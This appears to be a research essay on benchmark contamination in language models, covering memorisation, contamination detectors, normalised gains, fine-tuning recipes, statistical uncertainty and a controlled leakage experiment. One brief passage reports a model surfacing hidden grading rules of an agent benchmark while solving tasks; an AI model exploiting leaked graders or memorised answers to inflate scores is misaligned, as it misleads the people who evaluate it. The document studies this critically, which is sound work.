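| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
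| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 2.4 | 14.2 |

Memorisation inflated the score on MuSR less than on the other two benchmarks, even though MuSR has the largest total gain, which is usually interpreted as the least resistance to contamination. The ZebraLogic figures are less reliable, since about half of its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

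On the same murder mysteries, memorisation accounted for 3% of the gain for Olmo 3 Instruct and 95% for the base model Olmo-3-7B. The instruction-tuned model started well above chance, and it trained on reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for each mystery. It seems to have learned from that reasoning. In a shorter run, its accuracy reached 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. If it had only memorised which suspect was guilty, the quality of the reasoning should have mattered much less.

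The share of the gain due to memorisation in one study therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another. It depends on how much of the task the model already knows, how much one item reveals about the others, what the training examples contain besides the answer, and how many times they are repeated. For Qwen3-8B, memorisation was 56% of the gain after five passes over the exact copies and 67% after ten. There is no basis for attributing two thirds of a CoreEval gain to memorisation, because the CoreEval models classified short texts and trained on labels without written reasoning.

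CoreEval's experiments could supply the missing figures. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fifth and on three fifths of each test split, leaving the rest unseen. If they kept the models, they could score the leaked and unleaked items separately without further training. On the irony task, this would show how much of the 31-point gain from leaking a fifth of the posts extended to posts the models had not trained on.

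## Can a small gain mean that the model had already seen the test?

The test-only gain is the model's score after fine-tuning minus its zero-shot score. If the model memorised part of the test before the experiment, its zero-shot score is inflated and fine-tuning can add little to it. The small gain then makes a contaminated model look resistant to contamination.

Suppose a model answers every memorised item correctly and half of the others, and fine-tuning on the test raises its accuracy on those others to 95%. A model that had memorised none of the items before fine-tuning goes from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points. A model that had already memorised 80% of the items starts at 90%, because it gets all of those right and half of the rest. It ends at 99%, a gain of only 9 points.

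If k is the share of items the model had already memorised,

gain = (1 − k) × (95 − 50),

so the gain shrinks in direct proportion to the earlier exposure.

| Share already memorised | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| 20% | 60 | 96 | 36 |
| 50% | 75 | 97.5 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The added-test gain has the same weakness. If fine-tuning on the training split raises accuracy on the unmemorised items to 80%, and adding the test split raises it to 95%, the clean model gains 15 points from the test split. The model that had memorised 80% of the test gains only 3, because it was already at 96%.

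Earlier exposure to the test shrinks the gain only if it still inflates the model's starting score. It no longer does so if the model has forgotten the test items, as Bordt and colleagues' models largely did after further training.

Prior exposure may have affected CoreEval's results. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had already seen two of the datasets, emotion and stance. Emotion has the smallest average gain of the five tasks, but stance has the second largest, so any earlier exposure to stance left the models with plenty to learn. Prior exposure would not explain why the updated datasets had smaller gains than the originals, because it would have reduced the gains on the originals and made the difference between the two versions look too small.

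### A model with nothing left to gain

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a model that fits the last row of the table almost exactly. They tested four base models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu) on 20 benchmarks. In a normal test, the prompt contains a few solved examples and a question, and the software stops the model once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rule, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers.

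The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing, and excluded items that were in the prompt. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just any working program. Baidu's model copied a misspelling of "example" from one of the problems.

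| Model | HumanEval score | Problems reproduced | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 76.37 | 9.1% | 23.63 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 88.72 | 6.7% | 11.28 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 98.78 | 73.8% | 1.22 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 100.00 | 96.3% | 0 |

The last column is 100 minus the score. Qin and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on the test or measure δ1, so what follows is an inference from their scores. ERNIE already scored 100, so its gain could not be positive, and MiMo's could be at most 1.22 points. Ranking the four models by gain would probably make these two look the most resistant, although they had memorised far more of the test than the other two.

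The scores in the table come from prompts with three solved examples. Each score is an average over four attempts per problem, using whichever of three prompt templates worked best. ERNIE's zero-shot score might be lower, which would leave room for a gain. But much of that gain would probably come from learning the answer format, since the model could already write out nearly all the solutions.

Changing how the answers are marked would also leave room for the score to rise. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but runs more tests on each program. ERNIE scored 84.76 on it, and some of the solutions it had memorised may fail the additional tests. Fine-tuning on correct solutions could raise its score by up to 15 points, even though the model had already seen almost every problem.

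### How much did the leaked items raise the score?

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve some of the problems it can recite.

We can use the adjusted scores to calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately for leaked items and for the rest. The table gives approximate results for OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

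| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 76% | 50% |

GPQA is the clearest case of an inflated score. The other three models reproduced no complete GPQA questions, and ERNIE did about as well on the questions it did not reproduce as they did on the whole test. The leak seems to have raised ERNIE's score from about 50 to 59, so fine-tuning could add at most 41 points instead of about 50. The leaked questions may have been easier, in which case the effect was smaller.

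On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it had not recited as on those it had. It may have been able to solve most of them anyway, or it may have trained on them too without reciting them. The share of a test that a model can recite is therefore a poor estimate of how far its score is inflated. The example above was also too simple, since ERNIE got about a quarter of the leaked GPQA questions wrong.

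### Detectors that treat a small change as a warning

In several methods for detecting contamination, a very small change after a model receives more data from a benchmark counts instead as evidence that the model had already trained on that benchmark.

#### Adding examples to the prompt

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* argues that a contaminated model should improve more slowly than a clean one when fine-tuned on the suspect dataset, because it has less left to learn. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so the paper's method, CoDeC, puts examples in the prompt instead.

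CoDeC first measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an item x. It then places another item from the same dataset before x and measures again. The change is

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it,

and the contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. An unfamiliar dataset should have a low score, because one item usually helps a model predict the style and structure of the next. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra item adds little and may disrupt its recall.

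For example, the small model Pythia 1.4B had not trained on GSM8K. When a GSM8K problem about ticket prices came before one about the number of students in a class, most of the words in the second problem became more probable. When one physics abstract from the model's training data came before another, nearly all the words in the second abstract became less probable.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. Three simpler methods reached between 76% and 90%.

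The researchers also compared adding examples to the prompt with fine-tuning. They tracked the model's confidence on GSM8K and on its own training data as they added up to four examples or fine-tuned for about 60 steps. At a learning rate of about 0.00003, the two methods gave nearly the same curves. Confidence on GSM8K rose even at high learning rates, whereas on the training data even small updates could lower it early on. A contaminated model might therefore show no gain, or even a loss, after brief fine-tuning. However, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the text, not the accuracy of its answers.

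A high CoDeC score does not prove that the model trained on the test items. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also gave a high score for MMLU questions the model had not seen, so the method partly detects familiarity with a type of question. A model trained only on the training split could therefore get a high score. The researchers treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

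#### Fine-tuning on fresh text

In *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) actually fine-tuned the model, but on similar texts it could not have seen, such as Wikipedia articles about events after its release, rather than on the suspect texts themselves. They then measured how much the perplexity of each suspect text fell. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text.

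With LLaMA-7B, perplexity fell for other unseen Wikipedia texts but hardly changed for texts from the training data. Using the change in perplexity instead of perplexity alone raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.92, and about 100 fresh texts were enough to get most of that improvement.

Part of this success probably came from the dates. The unseen texts described later events, so fine-tuning on some of them could have made the others easier to predict. When Zhang and colleagues changed every year in the texts to 2023, the AUC fell to 0.71. They attribute the weaker results partly to the edits, which also change the probability of nearby words. On 20 parts of the Pile, a large public training dataset, the average AUC was only 0.625, compared with 0.503 for perplexity alone.

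The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered. After fine-tuning on a mixture of seen and unseen texts, the AUC on the Wikipedia data was 0.68, barely above the 0.64 for perplexity alone. Researchers who measure δ1 may unknowingly fine-tune on a partly leaked benchmark, which might likewise make seen and unseen examples harder to tell apart.

#### Fine-tuning on the benchmark itself

The method closest to δ1 is the Kernel Divergence Score, from *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* by Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025). They fine-tune a model on the benchmark for one pass, but measure changes in its embeddings instead of changes in its score. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model uses to represent an item. Fine-tuning should change the embeddings of unseen items more than those of items the model already knows.

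Let Z_i be the embedding of item i before fine-tuning. The similarity between items i and j is

K_ij = exp(−γ‖Z_i − Z_j‖²),

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If K′_ij is the similarity after fine-tuning, the contamination score is

S = −(1/E) × Σ |K_ij log(K_ij / K′_ij)|,

where the sum covers all pairs of items and E is the square root of the sum of all K_ij. The minus sign means that a smaller change gives a higher contamination score.

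To test the method, Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in 21 proportions, from none seen to all seen. They used Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when the score always rises with the share of seen texts. The correlation averaged 0.990 on three datasets and 0.944 on parts of the Pile, where seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. Without the fine-tuning step, the correlation on one of the three datasets fell from 0.999 to 0.683.

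They also tested the perplexity version of Zhang and colleagues' method on a collection of book excerpts. The method gave lower contamination scores when the model had seen more of the texts (correlation −0.777). Zhang and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.995 on the same collection with a different model. The direction of the change evidently depends on the model or the details of the fine-tuning.

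Kernel Divergence Scores can't be compared across models, so they can't show which of two models is more contaminated. The score's relationship with contamination was also much less linear after four training passes than after one, and CoreEval used three.

When Choi and colleagues applied the score to 11 real benchmarks and 13 models, the results seem to have depended heavily on benchmark size. On average, MATH-500, with 500 items, ranked as the most contaminated, while HellaSwag and the entailment dataset MNLI, with about 10,000 items each, ranked as the least. The other benchmarks fell between them almost exactly in order of size. One pass over a larger dataset involves more training steps, which could change the embeddings more even if the model had already seen the same share of the items. The formula is meant to correct for size but may not do so fully. The earlier experiments avoided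 this problem by keeping the number of texts fixed.

These detectors support the idea that models often change less when they are given familiar data. They don't show that a small δ1 usually comes from prior exposure, because none of them measured the gain in accuracy. A low starting score, like LLaMA-2's on GSM8K, also counts against prior exposure, because the model can hardly have known the answers before fine-tuning.

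### Correcting for a high starting score

A model can also score high before fine-tuning because it is good at the task. On OpenBookQA, DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% and reproduced none of the test, while ERNIE scored 98.6% and reproduced 85.4% of it. Neither could gain more than about 4 points from fine-tuning.

Dividing by the room available, as suggested earlier for δ2, corrects for this:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (100 − before).

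A model that rises from 90 to 98 gains 8 of the 10 points available, and one that rises from 50 to 90 gains 40 of 50. Both have a normalised gain of 0.8, which means they learned the same share of what they had been getting wrong, but the first looks five times as resistant when judged by raw gain.

The next table applies this correction to CoreEval's average scores on the original datasets.

| Model | δ1 | Normalised gain | Rank by δ1 | Rank by normalised gain |
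|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.01 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.45 | 0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.95 | 0.63 | 3 | 2 |
| Yi1.5-6B | 23.51 | 0.69 | 4 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 25.17 | 0.78 | 5 | 6 |
| Yi1.5-9B | 25.22 | 0.84 | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 26.50 | 0.82 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.16 | 0.74 | 8 | 5 |

Llama2-13B moves from last place to fifth, which confirms that its large gain was due in large part to its low starting score. Qwen2.5-7B still has the smallest gain. The new ranking matches the ranking by δ2, except that Yi1.5-6B and Llama2-13B swap places. Dividing by the available room gives nearly the same order as adding the training split, without any extra fine-tuning.

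However, the correction does not account for prior exposure. In the example at the start of this section, the clean model gained 45 of 50 available points and the contaminated model gained 9 of 10. Both have a normalised gain of 0.9, although the contaminated model had already memorised 80% of the test. A third model might start at 90% through ability alone and also finish at 99%. No formula that uses only the starting and final scores could distinguish it from the contaminated model.

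Normalised gain also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. MiMo's remaining 1.22 points on HumanEval amount to two problems, so solving one more would change its normalised gain by 0.5. ERNIE's normalised gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Screening models before the experiment

Researchers can check the models for contamination first and measure the gain only for those that pass, as Sun and colleagues did, although a contaminated model may still pass. This check would have excluded ERNIE from an experiment on HumanEval.

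Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared four kinds of check on 12 models. Three of the checks were searching training data for examples of a task, prompting models to produce such examples, and looking for outputs that matched a dataset's answers word for word. A positive result from any of these three is strong evidence, but they all miss many cases, for example when the training data stores the same item in a different format.

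Li and Flanigan's fourth check compared datasets from before and after each model's training data was collected. The models beat a baseline that always gives the most common label, and did so much more often on the older datasets, which included MRPC and RTE. This check is more likely to detect contamination but also to raise false alarms, since scores can differ for other reasons. They tried to rule out one of these reasons by confirming that the newer datasets were not harder for fine-tuned models.

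Even a test released after a model's training data was collected may not be new to the model. GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well on one such dataset, about central-bank statements. Li and Flanigan suggest that the dataset's creators had already tested it on OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI may have used those queries in later updates.

A check's result can depend on small details. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+, but only 6.1% together with that version's reference solutions, which can differ from those in the original HumanEval. If Qin and colleagues had applied their strict rule only to HumanEval+, ERNIE would have looked slightly less contaminated than MiMo, which had a rate of 7.9%. The strict rule can also raise false alarms. On WinoGrande, all four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the items, probably because a model given one sentence of a pair can easily write the other.

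The way researchers question a model also affects how much evidence of contamination they find. Qin and colleagues tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents that has hidden grading rules. While solving the tasks, the model mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks. When the researchers had it list the instructions it had received, it included such rules on 34 of 66. Screening based only on how the model solved the tasks would have missed most of these cases.

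Large models may be particularly hard to screen. The developers of Qwen 2.5 deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training split. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* reports a CoDeC score of 100% on that split for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but only 45% for the 72-billion-parameter version, well below the level the paper treats as suspicious. The paper suggests that larger models rely less on memorisation. That may be true, but a low score still can't rule out that a large model trained on the data.

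## How much does the gain depend on the training recipe, the model's size and chance?

A small gain can also mean that the fine-tuning was too weak to teach the model much. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on exact copies of murder mysteries, its accuracy on those mysteries rose from 55.4% to 71.9% after five passes over the data (a gain of 16.5 points) and to 99.2% after ten (a gain of 43.8 points).

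### What decides how much a model memorises

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The number of updates is

updates = passes × items / batch size,

where the batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. Three passes over the 1,421 emotion posts take about 530 updates with a batch size of 8, but about 2,130 with a batch size of 2. At the same learning rate, the second run will usually fit the answers more closely.

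LoRA adds further settings. With W for an original weight matrix and B and A for the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, the model uses

W + (α/r) × BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the whole addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 gives 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

A higher LoRA rank lets a model store more. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B at ranks from 4 to 1,024 on data that included medical records. When each record appeared ten times, the model memorised almost none of them at rank 4 and nearly half at rank 1,024. The study lowered the learning rate as it raised the rank, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that memorisation rose with rank,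 and that at any fixed rank performance eventually declined as the amount to be learned grew. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation stopped rising at a rank of about 50. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) links a larger α, another LoRA setting, to more word-for-word memorisation. To limit this, it recommends a moderate α with some dropout (randomly switching off parts of the added matrices during training).

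These experiments mostly measured how well models retained whole texts, which takes far more capacity than retaining labels. A choice among four labels carries at most 2 bits, so the emotion labels total less than 3,000 bits. Rank is therefore unlikely to limit memorisation in a classification test as much as the learning rate and the number of updates do.

The *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, says the learning rate is usually the most important setting. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says the usual scaling by 1/r makes the best learning rate roughly independent of the rank, r, but *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes. The best rate may also differ between models, so a single recipe can suit one model and barely train another. Measuring the gain at several learning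 rates would show whether a small gain persists when the training is stronger.

#### Repetition

*Hubble* tested the effect of repetition by inserting test items into pre-training text a known number of times. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, it measured how well the probability the model gave to an MMLU question showed whether the question had been in the training data. The AUC was 0.50 after one copy, which is no better than guessing, 0.58 after 16 copies, 0.75 after 64 and 1.00 after 256.

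The effect of test items also depends on how much other text the model is trained on and when the items appear. The same number of copies had a weaker effect on models trained on 500 billion tokens than on models trained on 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised the items when the developers inserted them only during the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they inserted them only during the last quarter than when they spread them throughout. Fine-tuning on the test split alone puts the items at the end of training with no other text around them, so even a few passes can have a large effect.

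#### Answer format

A model may memorise an answer and still fail to give it when the question is in a different format. *Hubble* inserted some WinoGrande items in the training data as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. Models tested in the other format scored lower on the inserted items than on items they had never seen. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. That score alone would make the benchmark look more resistant as contamination increased.

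Scores also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on MATH were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Scoring software can hide memorisation too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%. They worked with the program's developers to fix the error.

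### A gain of less than one point

In *DMind Benchmark*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interpret a very small gain as resistance to contamination. Their benchmark has 3,543 questions about Web3, a group of internet services built on blockchains. They fine-tuned three models on the raw questions and answers, using LoRA with rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Scores rose by 0.82 to 0.91 points. They conclude that "naive memorization yields negligible gains" and that high scores on the benchmark require genuine reasoning.

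If every question counted equally, a gain of 0.91 points would mean about 32 more correct answers out of 3,543. Either the models memorised very few answers, or they memorised many and could not use them in the test.

The first explanation is that the models did not learn the test answers during training. The settings alone are not enough to establish this, because Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate with a rank of 16, and their models gained between 12 and 31 points on average. A rank of 8 should still be enough to store a few bits for each of 3,543 questions. However, much of the gain in CoreEval probably came from learning the task, and learning the answer to one question about blockchains may not help much with the next. The models in the DMind experiment may have needed to memorise each answer separately, which could take more passes over the data or a higher learning rate.

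The second explanation is that the training and test formats differed. The models trained on raw question-and-answer pairs, but the test shuffled the options and asked for only the letter of the answer. If a model has learned that the answer to a question is B, it will be right only a quarter of the time after the four options are shuffled. If it has instead learned the text of the answer, it still has to match that text to the right letter. The test also used a temperature of 0.75, which could make the model miss some answers that it only weakly remembers.

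A researcher could decide between these explanations by giving the fine-tuned model each question exactly as it appeared in training, at temperature 0, and counting how many of the trained answers it reproduces. The researcher should also run this test on the model from before fine-tuning, because it will already produce some of those answers.

If the fine-tuned model reproduces hardly more of the answers than the untouched one, the training failed and the small gain is no evidence about the benchmark. If it reproduces nearly all of them, the small gain would mean that leaked question-and-answer pairs are of little use when the options are shuffled, which is an advantage of the test format. A second run with the options in their original order would show how much of the protection comes from shuffling.

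A check for memorisation needs a prompt that closely matches the training text. With a different prompt, a model might wrongly appear to have memorised nothing. Some *Hubble* models could produce a person's identification code when given all the text that preceded it in a memorised biography, but not when given only the person's name.

Running the same recipe on a test that models can certainly memorise, such as MMLU, would also help. LLaMA-2 reached 96% on MMLU after Zhou and colleagues trained it on the test questions. If the DMind recipe also raised MMLU scores by less than a point, the recipe would be the likely cause of the small gains.

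Even if the training worked, the conclusion about reasoning would go too far. The experiment tests only one kind of leak at one strength, and a model could also answer many of the questions by recalling facts about blockchains.

### Do larger models gain more?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores more for larger models. Their main example is Qwen2.5, where both δ1 and δ2 are higher for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. They say the trend is consistent across model families.

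But the larger models also had smaller batches, except on RTE, where every model had a batch size of 2. On the other four tasks, the batch size was 8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for Qwen2.5-14B, so the larger model probably had four times as many updates. The table shows how many more points the larger model in each pair gained than the smaller one, first averaged over those four tasks and then on RTE.

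| Models compared | Batch sizes on the other four tasks | Extra δ1, four tasks | Extra δ1, RTE | Extra δ2, four tasks | Extra δ2, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | 8 and 2 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Yi1.5-6B and 9B | 8 and 3 | 4.8 | −10.4 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Ministral-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B | 8 and 3 | 2.6 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With unequal batches, the larger model had higher δ1 and δ2 in all 12 comparisons. This trend largely disappeared when the batches were equal. The two Qwen models had almost the same δ1 on RTE (7.08 and 7.21), and the smaller model gained more in the other two pairs.

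The 100-point ceiling explains some of this. All six models finished RTE above 94, and Ministral-8B reached 100. Yi1.5-9B also started almost 9 points above Yi1.5-6B, which left it less to gain. Dividing each gain by the points the model had left to gain still does not restore the trend. The larger model gained a bigger share of those points in the Qwen pair (65% against 57%), but a smaller share in the Yi pair (76% against 94%) and the Mistral pair (83% against 100%).

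RTE is only one small task, so it cannot prove that batch size caused the trend on the others. Zhao and colleagues also do not report whether they used gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. Researchers often use it when a large model leaves little memory for a bigger batch. If Zhao and colleagues used it to give every model the same effective batch size, every model would have had the same number of updates.

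Batch size might also explain why the paper's two published averages of δ1 for the full leak differ. They are almost identical for RTE (15.10 and 15.08), but on the other four tasks the average from the experiment on leak size is 1.3 to 5.2 points higher. That experiment may have used different batch sizes, although the paper says that the training configurations were the same.

Batch size does not explain all the differences in gain between models. Qwen2.5-7B gained less on emotion than the other three models with a batch size of 8 (6.65 points, against 9.37 to 12.65). It also gained the smallest share of its possible improvement on RTE, so it seems to have learned less from this recipe than the others.

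The general claim about size may still be correct. In *Hubble*, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on the same text with the same insertions. The larger ones memorised more at the same number of copies, and their memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more from contamination, even though the test made up a smaller share of their training text. Both results come from pre-training. Zhao and colleagues could test the claim for fine-tuning by repeating the runs on the other four tasks with the same batch size for every model.

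### When training lowers the score

The gain can also be negative. Training on test items should not make a model worse at answering them, so a clear drop in score usually means the training damaged the model.

The largest drops in score in CoreEval came from fine-tuning on the text of RTE without the labels. All eight models scored lower, by about 5 points on average, and Ministral-8B fell 15.14 points, from 82.92 to 67.78. The learning rate was 0.001 for RTE but 0.00001 for the other four tasks, where scores hardly changed. A rate a hundred times higher could easily have disrupted the models' ability to follow the instructions or compare two passages.

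Ministral-8B gained the least of the eight models in this experiment, but that doesn't show that it is the most resistant. When the leak included the labels and the learning rate was ten times lower, it gained 17.08 points on RTE and got every answer right.

The learning rate is the most likely cause, but RTE also differs from the other tasks in its content and size. Repeating the RTE runs at the lower rate would show whether the learning rate is responsible. Testing the fine-tuned models on unrelated benchmarks would also show whether fine-tuning had damaged their general abilities, and Spiesberger and colleagues included five such benchmarks for this purpose.

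Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the gain is positive. If memorisation adds 10 points and damage removes 8, the gain is 2 points, and the model looks resistant although it has memorised a good deal. This could affect comparisons between an original benchmark and its update. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell by 4.73 points on the updated MRPC and by 3.57 on the updated irony posts. If the model was trained on the original items, it may have lost some general ability, which would make the updates look more resistant than they are. Memorised answers would hide the same loss on the original items.

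### How much could be chance?

A test is a limited sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

RTE has 277 test questions, so for a model that scores about 80%, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/277), or about 2.4 points. A different set of 277 equally difficult questions could easily move the score by 4 or 5 points. This formula is for accuracy, but the standard error of macro F1 is similar when the labels are about equally common.

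A gain compares two scores on the same questions, which removes some of the uncertainty, because a question that both models get right does not affect the difference. If a share u of the results change from wrong to right and a share d change from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

√((u + d − (u − d)²)/n).

Suppose that adding the test split to the training data corrects 24 of the model's 277 RTE answers and makes 5 correct ones wrong. Then δ2 is 6.9 points with a standard error of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 11 points. The model has almost certainly improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

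Comparing two models combines the uncertainty of both gains. If the two models' answers change independently, the difference between two such values of δ2 has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it would have to exceed 5 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. On RTE, the eight values of δ2 in CoreEval run from 5.43 to 9.02. That range is equivalent to about ten questions, too few to rank the models with any confidence.

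Averages over the five tasks are more reliable, because the other test splits have between 784 and 1,587 items. A similar rough calculation gives a standard error of a little over half a point for one model's average δ2. The choice of questions therefore cannot plausibly explain the difference between Qwen2.5-7B (4.74) and Yi1.5-9B (10.65), though it could easily explain the differences among the five models with averages between 6.84 and 7.70.

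#### Paired resampling

With the results for each question, a researcher can estimate this uncertainty without assuming how many answers changed. The procedure for RTE would be:

1. Draw 277 questions at random from the test, allowing the same question to come up more than once.
2. For each question drawn, take the results of every model before and after the test split was added.
3. Calculate δ2 for each model, and the difference between any two models.
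4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

If the range for the difference between two models includes zero, there is no clear evidence that one gained more than the other. Keeping each question's results together matters because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The method also works for macro F1, whose standard error has no simple formula.

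#### Repeated training runs

Resampling questions does not show how much the gain would vary if the researcher trained the model again. The order of the examples, the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the parts switched off by dropout are partly random, so a model trained a second time could memorise different answers. Zhao and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, which makes a given fine-tuned model's answers reproducible but does not remove the variation between training runs. The standard deviations in their appendix measure how the gains vary with the amount of data used, not between repeated runs.

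A better design would train each model perhaps five times with different random seeds and report the average gain and the spread. For δ2, the model trained only on the training split would also need several runs, because chance affects both scores. Repeating the runs under weaker and stronger recipes, like the mild and intensive ones Sun and colleagues used, would show whether the ranking of the models depends on the recipe.

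Chance can also enter through the choice of questions for each level of exposure. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers inserted different groups of questions different numbers of times. After further training, they found a significant effect only for the groups with the fewest and the most copies. They suspected that the result for the fewest copies came from differences between the groups of questions. Swapping the groups in a second run would test this.

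Larger groups make such accidents less likely. *Hubble* calculated in advance how many items it needed, and aimed for more than 1,000 with no copies and more than 1,000 with one copy. At a score of 80%, the standard error for 1,000 items is about 1.3 points, roughly half the figure for RTE.

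## Which experiments measure the effect of exposure more cleanly?

To isolate the effect of exposure, a researcher must score two versions of a model on a test item that only one of them trained on. Their other training should match in kind and amount. Neither gain in CoreEval isolates this effect, because one model in each comparison has had more training than the other. Comparing one model's scores on seen and unseen halves of a test keeps the training equal, but the two halves contain different items.

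### Two adapters and private facts

In LeakScale, Singh trains two copies of a model on opposite halves of a test and scores both on the whole test, so each item is used to train only one copy.

The tasks are new, and their answers depend on private facts. For example, a task might ask for a Python function that finds all records with a value above a threshold, without saying which of four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 or 9) to use. The prompt lists the four options and includes a code that identifies the task. A private register links the code to the correct threshold. A model that has not trained on the register can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

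The experiment has four steps:

1. Write 1,024 tasks in each of two domains, SQLite database queries and Python data transformations. Try all four values on hidden test data, and keep a task only if one value always works and each of the others fails at least a quarter of the time.
2. Divide each domain's tasks into two halves of 512, balanced by type of task and by the position of the correct answer.
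3. Fine-tune one set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, on the facts for the first half, and another on the facts for the second. Each fact appears 64 times. Both adapters also train on the same general examples.
4. Give every task to both adapters 16 times, rotating the order of the options, and run the code with the chosen value to check it.

For task i, let E_i be the share of correct answers from the adapter that trained on its fact, and U_i the share from the other adapter. The effect of exposure is the average difference over all n tasks:

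τ = (1/n) × Σ (E_i − U_i).

Singh ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points. The last two columns show the effect on tests with a reworded task and on tests with renamed tables or data fields.

| Model and domain | Without the fact | With the fact | Effect (95% interval) | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | 3.21 | 3.28 |
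| Mistral, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised the score in every case. Easier items cannot explain this, because each task is compared with itself. Fine-tuning in general cannot explain it either, because both adapters had the same amount. Prior exposure cannot have contributed, because the facts did not exist before the experiment. Knowing one fact also does not help with another task.

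The results after rewording are less impressive than they look, because the code and its correct value stay the same in every version and a model could recall the answer from the code alone. More surprisingly, renaming the fields roughly halved two of the effects, so recall must have depended partly on the surrounding text.

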